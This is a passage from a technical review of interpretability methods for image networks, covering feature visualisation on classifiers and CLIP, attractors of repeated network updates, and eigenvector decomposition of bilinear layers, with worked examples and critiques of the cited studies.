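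Fel and colleagues tested MACO on two vision transformers, FlexiViT and ViT, and on a convolutional network, ResNetV2, with 500 class images each. FID, which falls as the statistics of synthetic images approach those of real ones, was 231, 242 and 313 for MACO, against 250, 258 and 318 for the older Fourier method. The gains are modest, and all six scores are poor. The difference was larger when six other classifiers labelled the images. They recognised the intended class in 48% to 97% of the MACO images, depending on the pair of networks, but in only 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. In a test with 174 people, described in the appendix, MACO images at least doubled the odds of correctly predicting which of two partly covered photographs a network would respond to more strongly. The Fourier images gave no significant benefit over seeing no visualisation.

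It is less clear how much of this is due to the fixed magnitudes. On FlexiViT, removing the random crops and the noise raised MACO's FID from 208 to 325, slightly worse than the 313 scored by the older Fourier method, which uses ordinary scaling, without its own transformations. MACO still did slightly better than the older method on a measure of closeness to real images in the network's internal layers. Removing the crops and noise also raised MACO's average logit from about 5 to 11.7. Even with a natural spectrum, the search can evidently adjust the phases enough to find images that score very highly but look wrong. The constraint seems to help mainly in combination with the crops, which force the search to put a recognisable pattern in almost every part of the image.

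That may also explain the common complaint that the results are repetitive and hard to interpret, which *VITAL* reports for both MACO and the older Fourier method on ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer. If every random quarter of the picture has to score well, filling the picture with copies of the same part is a good solution. MACO is still fast, taking 23 to 28 seconds an image according to *VITAL*, compared with about 40 seconds for *VITAL*'s own class images.

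### Direct Ascent Synthesis: a sum of grids

Adding together pictures of different resolutions also favours large shapes. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) build an image from grids ranging from 1×1 (a single colour) to 224×224. They enlarge each grid to full size, add them up, and pass the sum through a tanh function to keep the pixel values in range. The search adjusts all the grids at once.

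Fort and Whitaker apply this to the image-text model CLIP, in which one network, V, turns an image into a vector and another, T, turns a text into a vector of the same kind. The score of image x for prompt p is the cosine of the angle between V(x) and T(p). Maximising this score is close to ordinary class inversion, except that the text vector replaces a class's weights, so the "class" can be any phrase. Fort and Whitaker maximise it over randomly shifted, noisy copies of the image. The stronger version uses three CLIP models at once, so a noise pattern that exploits only one of them raises the score only slightly.

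The formula for Δx also applies here, before the tanh. Suppose a row of four pixels is built from grids of one, two and four cells, each enlarged by copying its values. For the uniform pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), the coarsest grid contributes 4, the middle one 2 and the finest 1, so BBᵀ multiplies the pattern by 7. It multiplies the single edge (1, 1, −1, −1) by 3 and the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) by 1. The finest grid alone can represent any image, so no pattern is ruled out, but the search reaches smooth ones much sooner. The method is therefore a form of scaling, like that of Olah and colleagues, rather than a constraint like MACO's.

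Direct Ascent Synthesis takes no images from any dataset. It depends on data only through its CLIP models, which learned from a vast number of captioned pictures, so it is the closest of the three methods to being data-free. Fort and Whitaker's evidence for the multi-scale sum is mainly visual, consisting of pictures made with and without parts of the method. The available scores come from a competing method.

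### Implicit Inversion: the image as a small network

In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev and colleagues had already represented an image with a small neural network that takes a pixel's position (i, j) and returns its colour. The search changes the network's weights. Each weight affects many pixels, so broad patterns appear before details. They noted that the network's design heavily influences the picture and that deeper networks, for example, give finer detail.

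*Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia et al., 2026) uses the same idea with a network of five hidden layers, each with 256 units that apply a sine function to their input. The smoothness comes partly from the network's initialisation, which makes early layers produce slow waves and later layers faster ones. It does not come from a shortage of parameters, since the network has over 260,000 weights and the image has only 150,528 values. A schedule takes advantage of the initialisation by giving one layer at a time the highest learning rate, starting with the early layers.

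The full method has four stages:

1. From a large collection of captioned photographs, find the one whose caption best matches the prompt. Blur it heavily and fit the small network to the blurred version, while training the network to tolerate small changes to its weights.
2. Take the 256 captioned photographs nearest to the prompt and compute the rotation R that best turns their text vectors into their image vectors. CLIP places the two kinds of vector in slightly different regions, and the rotation is meant to bridge the gap.
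3. Over 400 steps, adjust the weights to bring the average image vector of 32 altered copies of the picture close to R·T(p).
4. During those steps, also pull that vector towards a weighted average for the eight photographs that best match the prompt.

The loss is the cosine distance to R·T(p) plus half the cosine distance to the average of the eight photographs. D'Orazio and colleagues also add phrases to the prompt that describe how a good picture should look. The method keeps CLIP's weights fixed and uses no trained generator, but it relies much more on data than the other two do, because it starts from a blurred real photograph and uses real photographs to help define its target.

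Another variant, called Plain, starts from random weights and omits the rotation and the pull towards photographs. The table gives scores on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. It also includes scores for the method in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024), which optimises pixels directly, with penalties and random alterations. The last column shows how well the picture matches the caption, as measured with CLIP.

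| Method | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score | Agreement with caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (Kazemi and colleagues) | 140.1 | 4.8 | 61.4 |
| *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 5.7 | 22.7 |
| *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 8.4 | 36.9 |
| Implicit Inversion, Plain | 92.7 | 9.5 | 46.9 |
| Implicit Inversion, full | 72.5 | 9.5 | 38.6 |

Pixel optimisation gives by far the best agreement with the caption, which is what the search maximises, but the lowest Inception Score. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the images score well with CLIP but don't look like anything recognisable. Adding the photographs to Implicit Inversion improves FID by 20 points but lowers the agreement with the caption. Most of the method's lead over Direct Ascent Synthesis remains in the Plain variant, which doesn't use the photographs, though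 the two methods differ in more than their parametrisation.

The evidence on the schedule is harder to interpret. In a smaller trial with 1,000 captions, removing it raised FID from 107 to 185, and stripes appeared before the overall layout had settled. The results also list an FID of 111 for a variant lacking both the schedule and the rotation, and 120 for one lacking both the schedule and the pull towards photographs. If those labels are right, removing a second component reverses most of the increase in FID caused by removing the schedule, which would be odd. The paper's discussion describes these variants as lacking only the rotation or only the pull towards photographs, so the labels may be wrong.

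D'Orazio and colleagues also started the search from deliberately unsuitable pictures, such as a city at night for a prompt about oranges in a bowl. The content still followed the prompt, but the starting picture affected the layout and, more strongly, the colours. The layout and colours of images made with the full method are therefore weak evidence about CLIP.

### Hidden generative knowledge, or an imposed spectrum?

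Fort and Whitaker conclude from their pictures that discriminative models, which learn only to tell inputs apart, have powerful generative capabilities. D'Orazio and colleagues write more cautiously that such models "may hold untapped generative potential". But both methods favour smooth images, so some of what looks natural in the pictures would appear regardless of what the network had learned.

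The clearest case is the spectrum. Fort and Whitaker note that their images keep the 1/f² spectrum of natural photographs, meaning that the energy of the waves (their squared magnitude) falls as 1/f², where f is frequency. Suppose the network had learned nothing and its gradient were pure noise, equally strong at all frequencies. If the stack contains a grid of every whole-number size from 1×1 to 224×224, BBᵀ multiplies each wave by an amount roughly proportional to 1/f. After one step of plain gradient ascent, the image's magnitudes would then fall as about 1/f and its energies as about 1/f². Real gradients are not pure noise and a real search takes many steps, so the final slope need not be exactly this. But because the method can produce such a slope from noise, the slope is not evidence of anything CLIP has learned.

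The magnitudes of the waves don't determine which objects appear in the image. Waves with natural magnitudes and random phases add up to something like clouds. When the image changes with the prompt and shows what the prompt describes, that content has to come from CLIP or from any retrieved photographs the method uses. Plain Implicit Inversion and Direct Ascent Synthesis don't use retrieved photographs, so their content must come from CLIP. Similarly, MACO gives all its images the same magnitudes, so any consistent difference between a transformer's "white shark" and a ResNet's must come from something other than the spectrum.

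Even so, some of what appears in a recognisable image may not have been learned. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) obtained good feature inversions and textures from a network with random weights. In those tasks the target activations came from a real image, so the network only had to preserve information, and its architecture was enough for that. A random network could not connect the word "castle" with towers, but it could still contribute to the sharpness of edges or the texture of a wall. Running the same search on an untrained copy of CLIP would show how much it contributes, but D'Orazio and colleagues do not report such a test.

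Without the pull towards real photographs, colours became harsher and small objects appeared twice. When they generated a picture of a monastery on a cliff at 448 pixels across instead of 224, a second building appeared. A model of how photographs are distributed would assign a lower probability to two buildings than to one, whereas CLIP's score for "monastery" is apparently not lowered much by the duplicate. CLIP seems to capture which shapes, textures and colours go with a phrase, but much less about how often and where they should occur. A model trained to match images with captions would be expected to learn roughly this, and the pictures do not justify calling it generative knowledge.

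The best FID in the table is 72.5, much worse than the 23.3 that a latent diffusion model, which is trained to generate images, reaches on the same kind of captions. CLIPAG, a 2023 method that fine-tunes CLIP with adversarial training and then optimises pixels, reaches 42.3. Adversarial training, which changes how the network responds to small perturbations, thus helped more than any of the coordinate changes tried on the unmodified network, even the one that started from a photograph.

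## Images as attractors of a repeated update

The searches described so far stop after a fixed number of steps or once a score passes a threshold, so the final image depends partly on the stopping rule. If a researcher instead repeats the same update until the image stops changing, the final image depends only on the update and, often, the starting image.

### Fixed points, attractors and basins

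Let F be an update that takes an image and returns an image of the same size. A fixed point is an image x* for which F(x*) = x*. It is an attractor if repeated updates converge to it from every sufficiently close starting image. Its basin is the set of all starting images from which the updates converge to it.

For a single number x, the update F(x) = 0.5x + 1 has the fixed point 2. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, halving the distance to 2 each time, so 2 is an attractor. The update F(x) = 2x − 2 has the same fixed point but doubles the distance, so 2.1 leads to 2.2, 2.4 and 2.8. The difference comes from the slope of F at the fixed point, which is 0.5 for the first update and 2 for the second.

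For images, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian J, a table of the rates at which each output pixel changes with each input pixel. Near a fixed point, an update turns a small displacement v into approximately Jv. The eigenvalues of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks displacements along certain directions. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2020) explains that a fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, and cannot be one if any eigenvalue is above 1 in absolute value. The paper also gives a rough estimate that if each direction were as likely to grow as to shrink, a fixed point in d dimensions would be an attractor with probability 1/2^d. This probability would be tiny for images, where d is in the thousands, so the existence of attractors needs an explanation.

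An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, often through a shorter list of numbers called the latent code. Its output is an image, so it can be used as the next input. A classifier takes in 150,528 numbers and returns perhaps 1,000 scores, so iterating it requires a way to turn scores back into an image. The gradient of a score with respect to the input can do this, because it has one value for each pixel value.

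### A loop around a classifier

Take a score f, such as a class logit, and the update

x ← (1 − λ)x + η∇f(x)

This update is gradient ascent with step size η and the squared-norm penalty of Simonyan and colleagues, written as a decay with λ = 2ημ, where μ is the penalty weight. The following analysis of its attractors is a new derivation, not a result from the literature, but it uses only the stability condition above.

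At a fixed point, x = (1 − λ)x + η∇f(x), and therefore

λx = η∇f(x)

A prototype found in this way is a multiple of the network's own gradient at that image.

Many classifiers consist of layers that are linear except for units that set negative inputs to zero. Their logits are piecewise linear: the space of images divides into regions, and inside each region f(x) = g·x + b, with a constant gradient g. The only possible fixed point inside a region is x* = (η/λ)g, and it exists only if that image lies in the region. Subtracting x* from both sides of the update gives

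x_new − x* = (1 − λ)(x − x*)

The Jacobian is 1 − λ times the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are 1 − λ. The fixed point is an attractor if |1 − λ| < 1, or equivalently 0 < λ < 2. When λ is between 1 and 2, the image overshoots x* and approaches it from alternate sides. When λ is 0, as in the plain search, an image that stays in a region with a non-zero gradient never settles.

If the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere and λ = η = 0.1, the fixed point is (3, 4). A blank image becomes (0.3, 0.4), then (0.57, 0.76). Each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the fixed point, so less than 1% is left after 44 steps. The search reaches the same image from (40.6, −29.2), which the two-pixel classifier could not distinguish from (0.6, 0.8). The decay removes whatever the classifier does not respond to, so a clean background in the final image is a result of the method.

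With more than one region, there can be more than one attractor. Consider

f(x) = max(3x₁ + 4x₂, 4x₁ − 3x₂)

which a small network can compute. The first expression is larger when 7x₂ > x₁. With the same λ and η, (3, 4) lies in the first region and (4, −3) in the second, so both are attractors, and each region is the basin of its own attractor. The faint starting image (0.1, 0.1) leads to (3, 4), while (0.1, −0.1) leads to (4, −3). Both final images score exactly 25.

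This explains why different starting noise can give different prototypes of one class, even when every search has converged. Neither image in the example is more correct than the other. If a researcher runs the search from 100 noise images and 90 of them reach the same prototype, that prototype has a large basin for this kind of noise, but a large basin does not necessarily make the prototype important for classifying photographs.

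Some regions have no attractor. If the second expression is x₁ instead of 4x₁ − 3x₂, its candidate is (1, 0), which lies in the region where the first expression is larger. A search that starts at (0, −1) heads towards (1, 0), crosses the boundary, and ends at (3, 4). The update may also never settle. If the minimum of the two original expressions replaces the maximum, neither region contains its candidate, and the image eventually alternates between about (3.53, 0.32) and (3.47, 0.68). A smaller step narrows the gap between these two images.

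For smooth scores, including softmax probabilities in networks with smooth units, the Jacobian of the update is (1 − λ)I + ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. A fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue of H there lies between −(2 − λ)/η and λ/η, which is between −19 and 1 for the values above. If the score curves upwards too steeply, the update moves nearby images away from the fixed point, and if it curves downwards too steeply, the steps overshoot.

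A converged image can still look unnatural. The fixed point is proportional to the gradient there, so if the gradient is full of high-frequency noise, the image is too. Building the image as x = Bz and applying the decay to z changes the condition to x = (η/λ)BBᵀ∇f(x), which makes the fixed point proportional to a gradient smoothed as described earlier. Random shifts before each step make every update slightly different, so the image may keep changing instead of converging.

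### Attempts on ordinary classifiers

Few researchers have applied this kind of analysis to a standard image classifier. The closest attempt is by Basener (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning using Topological Dynamical Systems, Index Theory, and Homology*. Basener used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, which recognised handwritten digits from MNIST with 97% accuracy. Starting from the MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each, Basener repeatedly moved each image by 0.05 times the gradient of a class probability.

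After 99 steps the images had gathered in what appeared to be ten places, one for each digit. The basin of each place seemed to match the region the network assigns to that digit. With every step the probability rose and the images looked less like digits. Basener suggests that the images first move quickly to a surface far from the data and then drift slowly along it towards the maximum.

The ten places where the images gather may not be true attractors. The update has no decay term, and in a network like this one a class probability can usually keep rising towards 1 without reaching it. Its gradient then shrinks towards zero, and the image almost stops changing. Ninety-nine steps are too few to distinguish this slowdown from convergence. The evidence also comes from plots of two principal components, where two separate attractors for the same digit could look like one. Whether or not these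 are true attractors, the images lose any resemblance to digits, and this agrees with the noise that plain pixel searches produce on larger networks.

Other methods run a similar loop for a practical purpose. *Fantastic DNN Classifiers and How to Identify them without Data* (2023) describes making class prototypes by starting from a random image and taking repeated gradient steps that bring the classifier's output closer to a chosen set of probabilities. This is class inversion without training data, and the derivation above suggests that these prototypes can also vary with the random start.

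Feng, Zhang and Lai (2019), in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, updated images without using gradients. They designed classifiers with a hidden layer near the end that has as many units as the image has pixel values, and fed that layer's output back in as the next input. They trained a network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Early in training, this loop settled on a single fixed point. Later it ran through repeating cycles, and later still it became chaotic, so that two almost identical starting images ended far apart. The network's test loss was lowest after seven passes through the data, near the boundary with chaos. Versions of the deeper architectures ResNet and DenseNet also moved towards that boundary as they became more accurate. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a review, treats this feedback loop as a general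 way to study feed-forward networks.

Feng and colleagues suggest that researchers might retrieve the "stable" patterns in such networks to explain what the networks have learned. These patterns are hard to read as pictures because a layer's output is not an image just because it has as many units as pixels. Nothing ties unit 17 to pixel 17. In a fully connected network, shuffling the units of that layer, along with the weights applied to their outputs, leaves every class score the same but changes the iterated map and its attractors. The attractors therefore depend partly on an arbitrary numbering of the units.

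*Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses "attraction basin" more loosely, measuring a basin's size by how much noise can be added to an image before the classifier's accuracy falls. It reports large basins for the digits 0 and 2 and a much smaller one for 9. This measures robustness and involves no repeated update or final image.

### Autoencoders that store their training images

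The strongest results on attractors concern autoencoders. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained one with ten layers of 1,024 units on 500 small ImageNet photographs until its reconstruction error was below 10⁻⁸. It then reproduced each photograph almost exactly, so all 500 were effectively fixed points. They found that every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at each photograph was below 1 in absolute value, which made all 500 attractors.

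Fitting the training images exactly does not guarantee that they become attractors. A network that returned every input unchanged would also have zero error, but every image would be a fixed point and none an attractor, so iterating it would reveal nothing. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that training creates an attractor when there is a single training example. For larger sets they rely on experiments, in which attractors appeared with every combination of activation function, optimiser and starting weights that reached a low enough error. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) had already described training examples as attractors and used the same eigenvalue test.

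In the 500-image network, iteration usually restored a training photograph after noise or coloured squares had covered part of it. Some damaged photographs converged to a different, similar-looking training image instead. Iterating from 40,000 test photographs and 20,000 images of random noise revealed no spurious attractors, meaning attractors that are not training images, although other autoencoders in the study did have some.

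Repeatedly applying such a network to random noise is enough to recover training images, without an image prior or any data. A single application may not show whether an image was stored. An autoencoder that stored 2,000 MNIST digits sometimes returned a new digit almost unchanged after one application, but further iterations turned it into one of the stored digits.

In a two-dimensional example, the basins of attraction did not follow ordinary distance, so repeated updates may not take an image to the nearest training image. *Topological properties of basins of attraction* (2020) shows that, under certain conditions on a network of limited width, the basin of a training point must extend to infinity even if other training points surround it on all sides. The set of points nearest to a surrounded training point is bounded, so it cannot be the same as that point's basin.

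None of this applies to classifiers. The autoencoder is trained to satisfy F(x) = x at every training image, whereas a classifier is trained only to give the right label. In the loop derived above, a training photograph would be a fixed point only if it were proportional to the gradient of the logit at that photograph, and ordinary training does not enforce this. Researchers who recover training images from classifiers use other methods.

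### Attractors computed from noise

Most autoencoders in use learn from far more images than they could store. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, study what their attractors contain. They iterate in the space of latent codes instead of pixels. If D is the decoder, which turns a code z into an image, and E is the encoder, which turns an image into a code, then one update is

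z ← f(z) = E(D(z))

At each point z of the latent space, the difference f(z) − z is an arrow from z to the code that the next update produces. Together these arrows form what is called the latent vector field, which is zero at the fixed points.

Fumero and colleagues argue that several common choices make f contractive, meaning that it brings nearby codes closer together. Weight decay shrinks the weights, a short latent code limits how many directions f can preserve, and training on noisy or masked images makes the network insensitive to small changes. They also found that 12 untrained vision networks all reduced the variance of random inputs.

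They prove that under contraction the arrows point towards codes that are more probable under the training distribution, and that the attractor is a local peak of that distribution. The detailed version of the theorem assumes contraction throughout a convex region that contains every fixed point. Contraction would move any two fixed points in that region closer together, but fixed points do not move, so there can be only one. The theorem therefore strictly covers only networks with a single attractor. Evidence for networks with thousands of attractors has to come from experiments.

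One experiment used 30 convolutional autoencoders, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR, with latent codes of between 2 and 512 numbers. When the code had 16 numbers or fewer, the attractors tended to resemble individual training images and the error on new images was high. With longer codes, the error fell and the attractors looked less like training images. These networks memorised images because their codes were too short, whereas the 500-image network had capacity to spare. Training on fewer images also increased memorisation.

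They also tracked one MNIST autoencoder during training. At first all codes converged to a single attractor, but the number of attractors grew with training. The attractors reached from random noise also became more similar to those reached from training images, which is the main reason to hope that noise alone can reveal something about the data.

The data-free test used the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which had learned from the large Laion-2B collection. It went as follows:

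1. Draw 4,096 random codes from a Gaussian distribution, as many as there are numbers in a code.
2. Apply f to each until it converges, which gives a dictionary of 4,096 attractors.
3. Take 500 test images from each of six datasets and encode them.
4. Approximate each code as a weighted sum of a few attractors. The algorithm picks the attractor that best matches what is still unexplained, refits all the weights, and repeats.
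5. Decode the sum and measure its squared error.

The datasets were Laion-2B, ImageNet, CIFAR-100, Places365 (scenes), EuroSAT (satellite images) and PatchCamelyon (tissue samples). For comparison, Fumero and colleagues repeated the reconstructions with a random orthonormal basis of the latent space. On all six datasets, the attractors gave a lower error for the same number of vectors. Fumero and colleagues report the errors only as curves, and show example reconstructions from 5% of the dictionary, or about 205 attractors. The result also held for the larger autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL.

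(One table in the appendix gives the code a size of 4 × 8 × 8, or 256 numbers. No more than 256 vectors can be at right angles to one another in that space, so the 4,096 in the text is more likely to be correct.)

The random basis is a weak baseline because it is not biased towards smooth or regular patterns, while the codes of real images presumably have plenty of regularity. A fixed set of cosine waves might therefore beat it too, without containing anything the network had learned. The experiment shows that the attractors suit images better than random directions do, but a comparison with cosine waves would be needed to tell how much of this reflects the training data in particular.

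The decoded attractors support that caution. The paper's introduction describes noise attractors as revealing semantic information, but according to the appendix, the attractors of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder show geometric and texture patterns without recognisable meaning, much like the elements of a basis. They are useful for rebuilding images but would make poor prototypes of a dog or a castle.

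In another experiment, Fumero and colleagues used the paths images take to their attractors to detect images from other datasets. They computed attractors from 2,000 training images for a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet, so this test was not data-free. They then measured how far a new image's path stayed from those attractors. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, the method wrongly accepted between 26% and 30% of the images from each of four other datasets. Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a set of features is, wrongly accepted between 31% and 88%.

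Fumero and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not transfer directly to classifiers, because a classifier has no decoder that maps back to its input. They therefore paired the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP2 with existing decoders and ran 300 updates starting from 500 ImageNet images. The codes stayed bounded, and the changes between successive images fell close to zero. The changes between successive codes shrank at first but levelled off after about 150 updates, so the experiment did not establish convergence to individual attractors. Even if it had, an attractor would show a combination of what the encoder and decoder had learned, because the decoder was itself trained on images.

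### When features become attractors

In the networks above, the attractors are whole images or texture patterns. A Hopfield network, a much older model of memory, can have attractors that are the hidden ingredients of its examples. It has N units with values of +1 or −1. The weight between units i and j is

J_ij = (1/N) Σ ξ_i ξ_j

where the sum runs over the stored examples ξ. An update sets each unit to the sign of the weighted sum of the others. With random, unrelated examples, the network can store about 0.138N of them as attractors.

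Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, consider a Hopfield network that stores examples made by mixing a limited set of hidden features. When there are few examples, each one is an attractor. As more are added, the network exceeds its capacity and the examples stop being attractors. Negri and others had earlier found that with still more examples the features themselves become attractors, although none was ever stored by itself. Kalaj and colleagues show that beyond this point mixtures of features become attractors too, so the stored examples are once again stable, as are new examples made from the same features.

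This is close to what researchers hope to find with feature visualisation, though the features are hard to reach in practice. The network returns to a feature if it starts near one, but from a random start it very probably ends in a state unrelated to any of them. Kalaj and colleagues know of no way to find the features without some prior information about them. The result is also limited to artificial binary data and weights set by a formula, and nobody has shown the same transition in a trained image classifier.

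Something similar does happen with handwritten digits in a network that combines feed-forward layers with a recurrent memory. According to *Brain-like combination of feedforward and recurrent network components achieves prototype extraction* (2022), the network's attractors worked as prototypes, often several for each digit, such as one for a two with a loop and another for a two without. A nine with an open loop could end at the prototype of a four. The network learned these prototypes without labels, so they reflect similarity of shape rather than the boundaries a classifier would draw.

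### Classifiers designed to have attractors

A researcher building a new classifier can give it attractors from the start. In *Semiotics Networks Representing Perceptual Inference*, Kupeev and Nitzany (2023) place an autoencoder in front of an ordinary classifier and train it on the classifier's training set, so that it stores those images as attractors. The autoencoder runs repeatedly on each input, and the classifier receives the result. A randomised version, which represents each input by a set of attractors, beat the original classifier when there was little training data. The attractors come from the autoencoder and would be the same with a different classifier, although Kupeev and Nitzany describe them as images that the whole network perceives.

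Other designs dispense with the separate classifier. Marino, Buffoni and colleagues (2024), in *Stable attractors for neural networks classification via ordinary differential equations (SA-nODE)*, assign one unit to each pixel and let the units evolve in continuous time. Each unit on its own tends towards one of two values, a or −a, and a trainable matrix A couples the units. For each class, the researchers choose a pattern φ made up of these two values and construct A so that Aφ = 0. The coupling then vanishes at φ, which makes it a fixed point. It is stable if every eigenvalue of A is below 8a²γ/β, where γ is the strength of the pull towards ±a and β is the strength of the coupling. (In continuous time, stability requires displacements to shrink at a negative rate, which replaces the condition that eigenvalues be below 1.)

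To classify an image, the system starts from its pixels and runs until it settles near one of the patterns. It correctly classified 98.06% of test images in MNIST and 88.21% in Fashion-MNIST. *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers* (2024) reports 97.2% on MNIST for a related model and notes that the target patterns can in principle be anything. *Robust Image Classification in the Presence of Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Samples* (2024) describes another way to build such a system, by feeding a network's output back into its input and training the desired patterns as attractors.

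The researcher chooses the attractor patterns, such as a picture of a seven for the class "seven", so looking at them reveals nothing about what the network has learned. Training instead changes the basins of attraction, which determine the class boundaries, as *Train Stochastic Non Linear Coupled ODEs to Classify and Generate* (2025) points out. Learning what such a classifier responds to would require examining which images flow to each pattern.

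*Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes* (Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) removes some of the restrictions on these models. The chosen points stay fixed whatever values the trainable weights take, but their stability has to be learned. Training made them stable even when every direction around them was unstable at the start. The classifier is about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same size and takes more computation to run, so its advantage is that it is easier to analyse.

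In one of their examples, a disk of points from one class lies inside a ring of points from another. Paths under such a system cannot cross in two dimensions, so the inner class cannot get past the ring to reach its planted point. Training instead created a new attractor inside the ring, and the classifier still achieved high accuracy because it assigns each input to the nearest planted point. Checking only the accuracy, or only the planted patterns, would not have revealed the new attractor.

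## Reading features from a basis in the weights

Gradient ascent and repeated updates both start with an image and change it until the network responds in a certain way. Some features do not need this search because the weights that define them already have the form of a picture. A researcher can find others by using linear algebra to split a set of weights into a sum of simpler pieces. These pieces form a basis, like the waves in a Fourier transform, but they come from the trained network instead of being chosen by the researcher.

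### First-layer filters and the trouble with deeper layers

A filter in the first layer of a convolutional network has one weight for each colour value in a small patch of the image, for example 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. Its output at each position is the inner product of the weights and the patch. As with the two-pixel classifier, the patch of a given length that gives the largest output is proportional to the weights, so displaying the weights as a colour picture shows what the filter responds to most strongly. In networks trained on photographs, many of these pictures show edges or stripes at a particular angle, or a contrast between two colours.

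A second-layer filter has weights for every first-layer channel, perhaps 64 of them instead of three colours, so it cannot be displayed directly as an image. If the layers were linear, multiplying its weights by those of the first layer would give a weight for each pixel, which could be displayed. This fails when the first-layer units set negative inputs to zero. Suppose two such units have the weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a second-layer unit adds their outputs. For an image (x₁, x₂) the sum is |x₁|, so the second-layer unit responds whenever the first pixel is far from zero, whether bright or dark. But multiplying the weights gives (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (0, 0), a blank picture.

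A researcher can avoid this problem by building the network from a different kind of layer, studying only its linear parts, or fixing an input image, near which the whole network is approximately linear.

### Bilinear layers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, built classifiers from bilinear layers. A unit in such a layer has two weight vectors, w and r, and outputs the product (w·x)(r·x). Nothing is set to zero. The class score is a weighted sum of these products, with a weight u for each unit, and its features follow from the weights in four steps:

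1. Write each unit's output as xᵀ(wrᵀ)x, where wrᵀ is the table with wᵢrⱼ in row i and column j.
2. Add up the tables of all units, each multiplied by its u, to get a single table Q for the class. The score is now xᵀQx, the sum of Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of inputs.
3. Replace Q with the average of itself and its transpose. The score stays the same, because xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ.
4. Compute the eigenvectors vᵢ of Q and their eigenvalues λᵢ. Because Q is now symmetric, the eigenvalues are real numbers and the eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to one another.

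The score then becomes

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

This rewrites the layer exactly. Each eigenvector contributes its squared dot product with x, multiplied by its eigenvalue. If x is an image, each eigenvector is an image of the same size.

Take a single unit with w = (1, 0), r = (0, 1) and u = 2. Its score is 2x₁x₂, and step 3 gives Q = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1. So

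2x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − (x₁ − x₂)²/2

The uniform patch (1, 1) scores 2 − 0 = 2 and the edge (1, −1) scores 0 − 2 = −2. The unit therefore responds positively to uniform patches and negatively to edges, which can't be seen from either of its weight vectors alone. The dark patch (−1, −1) also scores 2, because squaring removes the sign. An eigenvector and its negative are therefore the same feature, and a picture of one could equally be shown with its colours reversed.

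This also gives class inversion an exact answer. Among images of length 1, the highest possible score is the largest eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector and its negative both reach it. Gradient ascent would also find one of these images. The gradient is 2Qx, so taking small steps and rescaling the image to length 1 each time amounts to the power method, a standard way to compute the top eigenvector. It works from almost any starting image, but not from a blank one, where the gradient is zero. The search returns only one eigenvector, while the decomposition also gives the others, including those with negative eigenvalues, which lower the score.

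### Eigenvectors for digits and clothing

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each with a linear layer, a bilinear layer and an output layer. They used the weights of the first linear layer to turn the eigenvectors into pictures.

For most digits, the top positive eigenvector showed either a stroke typical of that digit or something like the whole digit. For 5, the first two eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two to the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors showed evidence against a class. For example, the first one for 4 showed a stroke that would turn a 4 into a 9. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors looked more like local edge detectors, such as one for the gap between trouser legs.

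Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. An earlier paper on the same method, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), kept 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit and lost less than 1% in accuracy. The top eigenvectors were also similar across networks trained from different random weights. In the later paper, the cosine similarity between corresponding eigenvectors was 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical pictures and unrelated directions give a value near 0.

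A picture of a single eigenvector can still mislead. In the earlier paper, the three digits that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector for 1 responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancelled this effect. The later paper describes a badly drawn 5 that matched the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 least. A prototype made by maximising the score for 5 would not show how the positive and negative eigenvectors combined to produce this result.

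The squaring also lets one eigenvector combine two features. Some eigenvectors for the digit 1 had a stroke at one slant in their positive part and a stroke at another slant in their negative part. An image that matches only one of the strokes scores highly, but an image that matches both does not. This is a small example of the mixed units found in larger networks.

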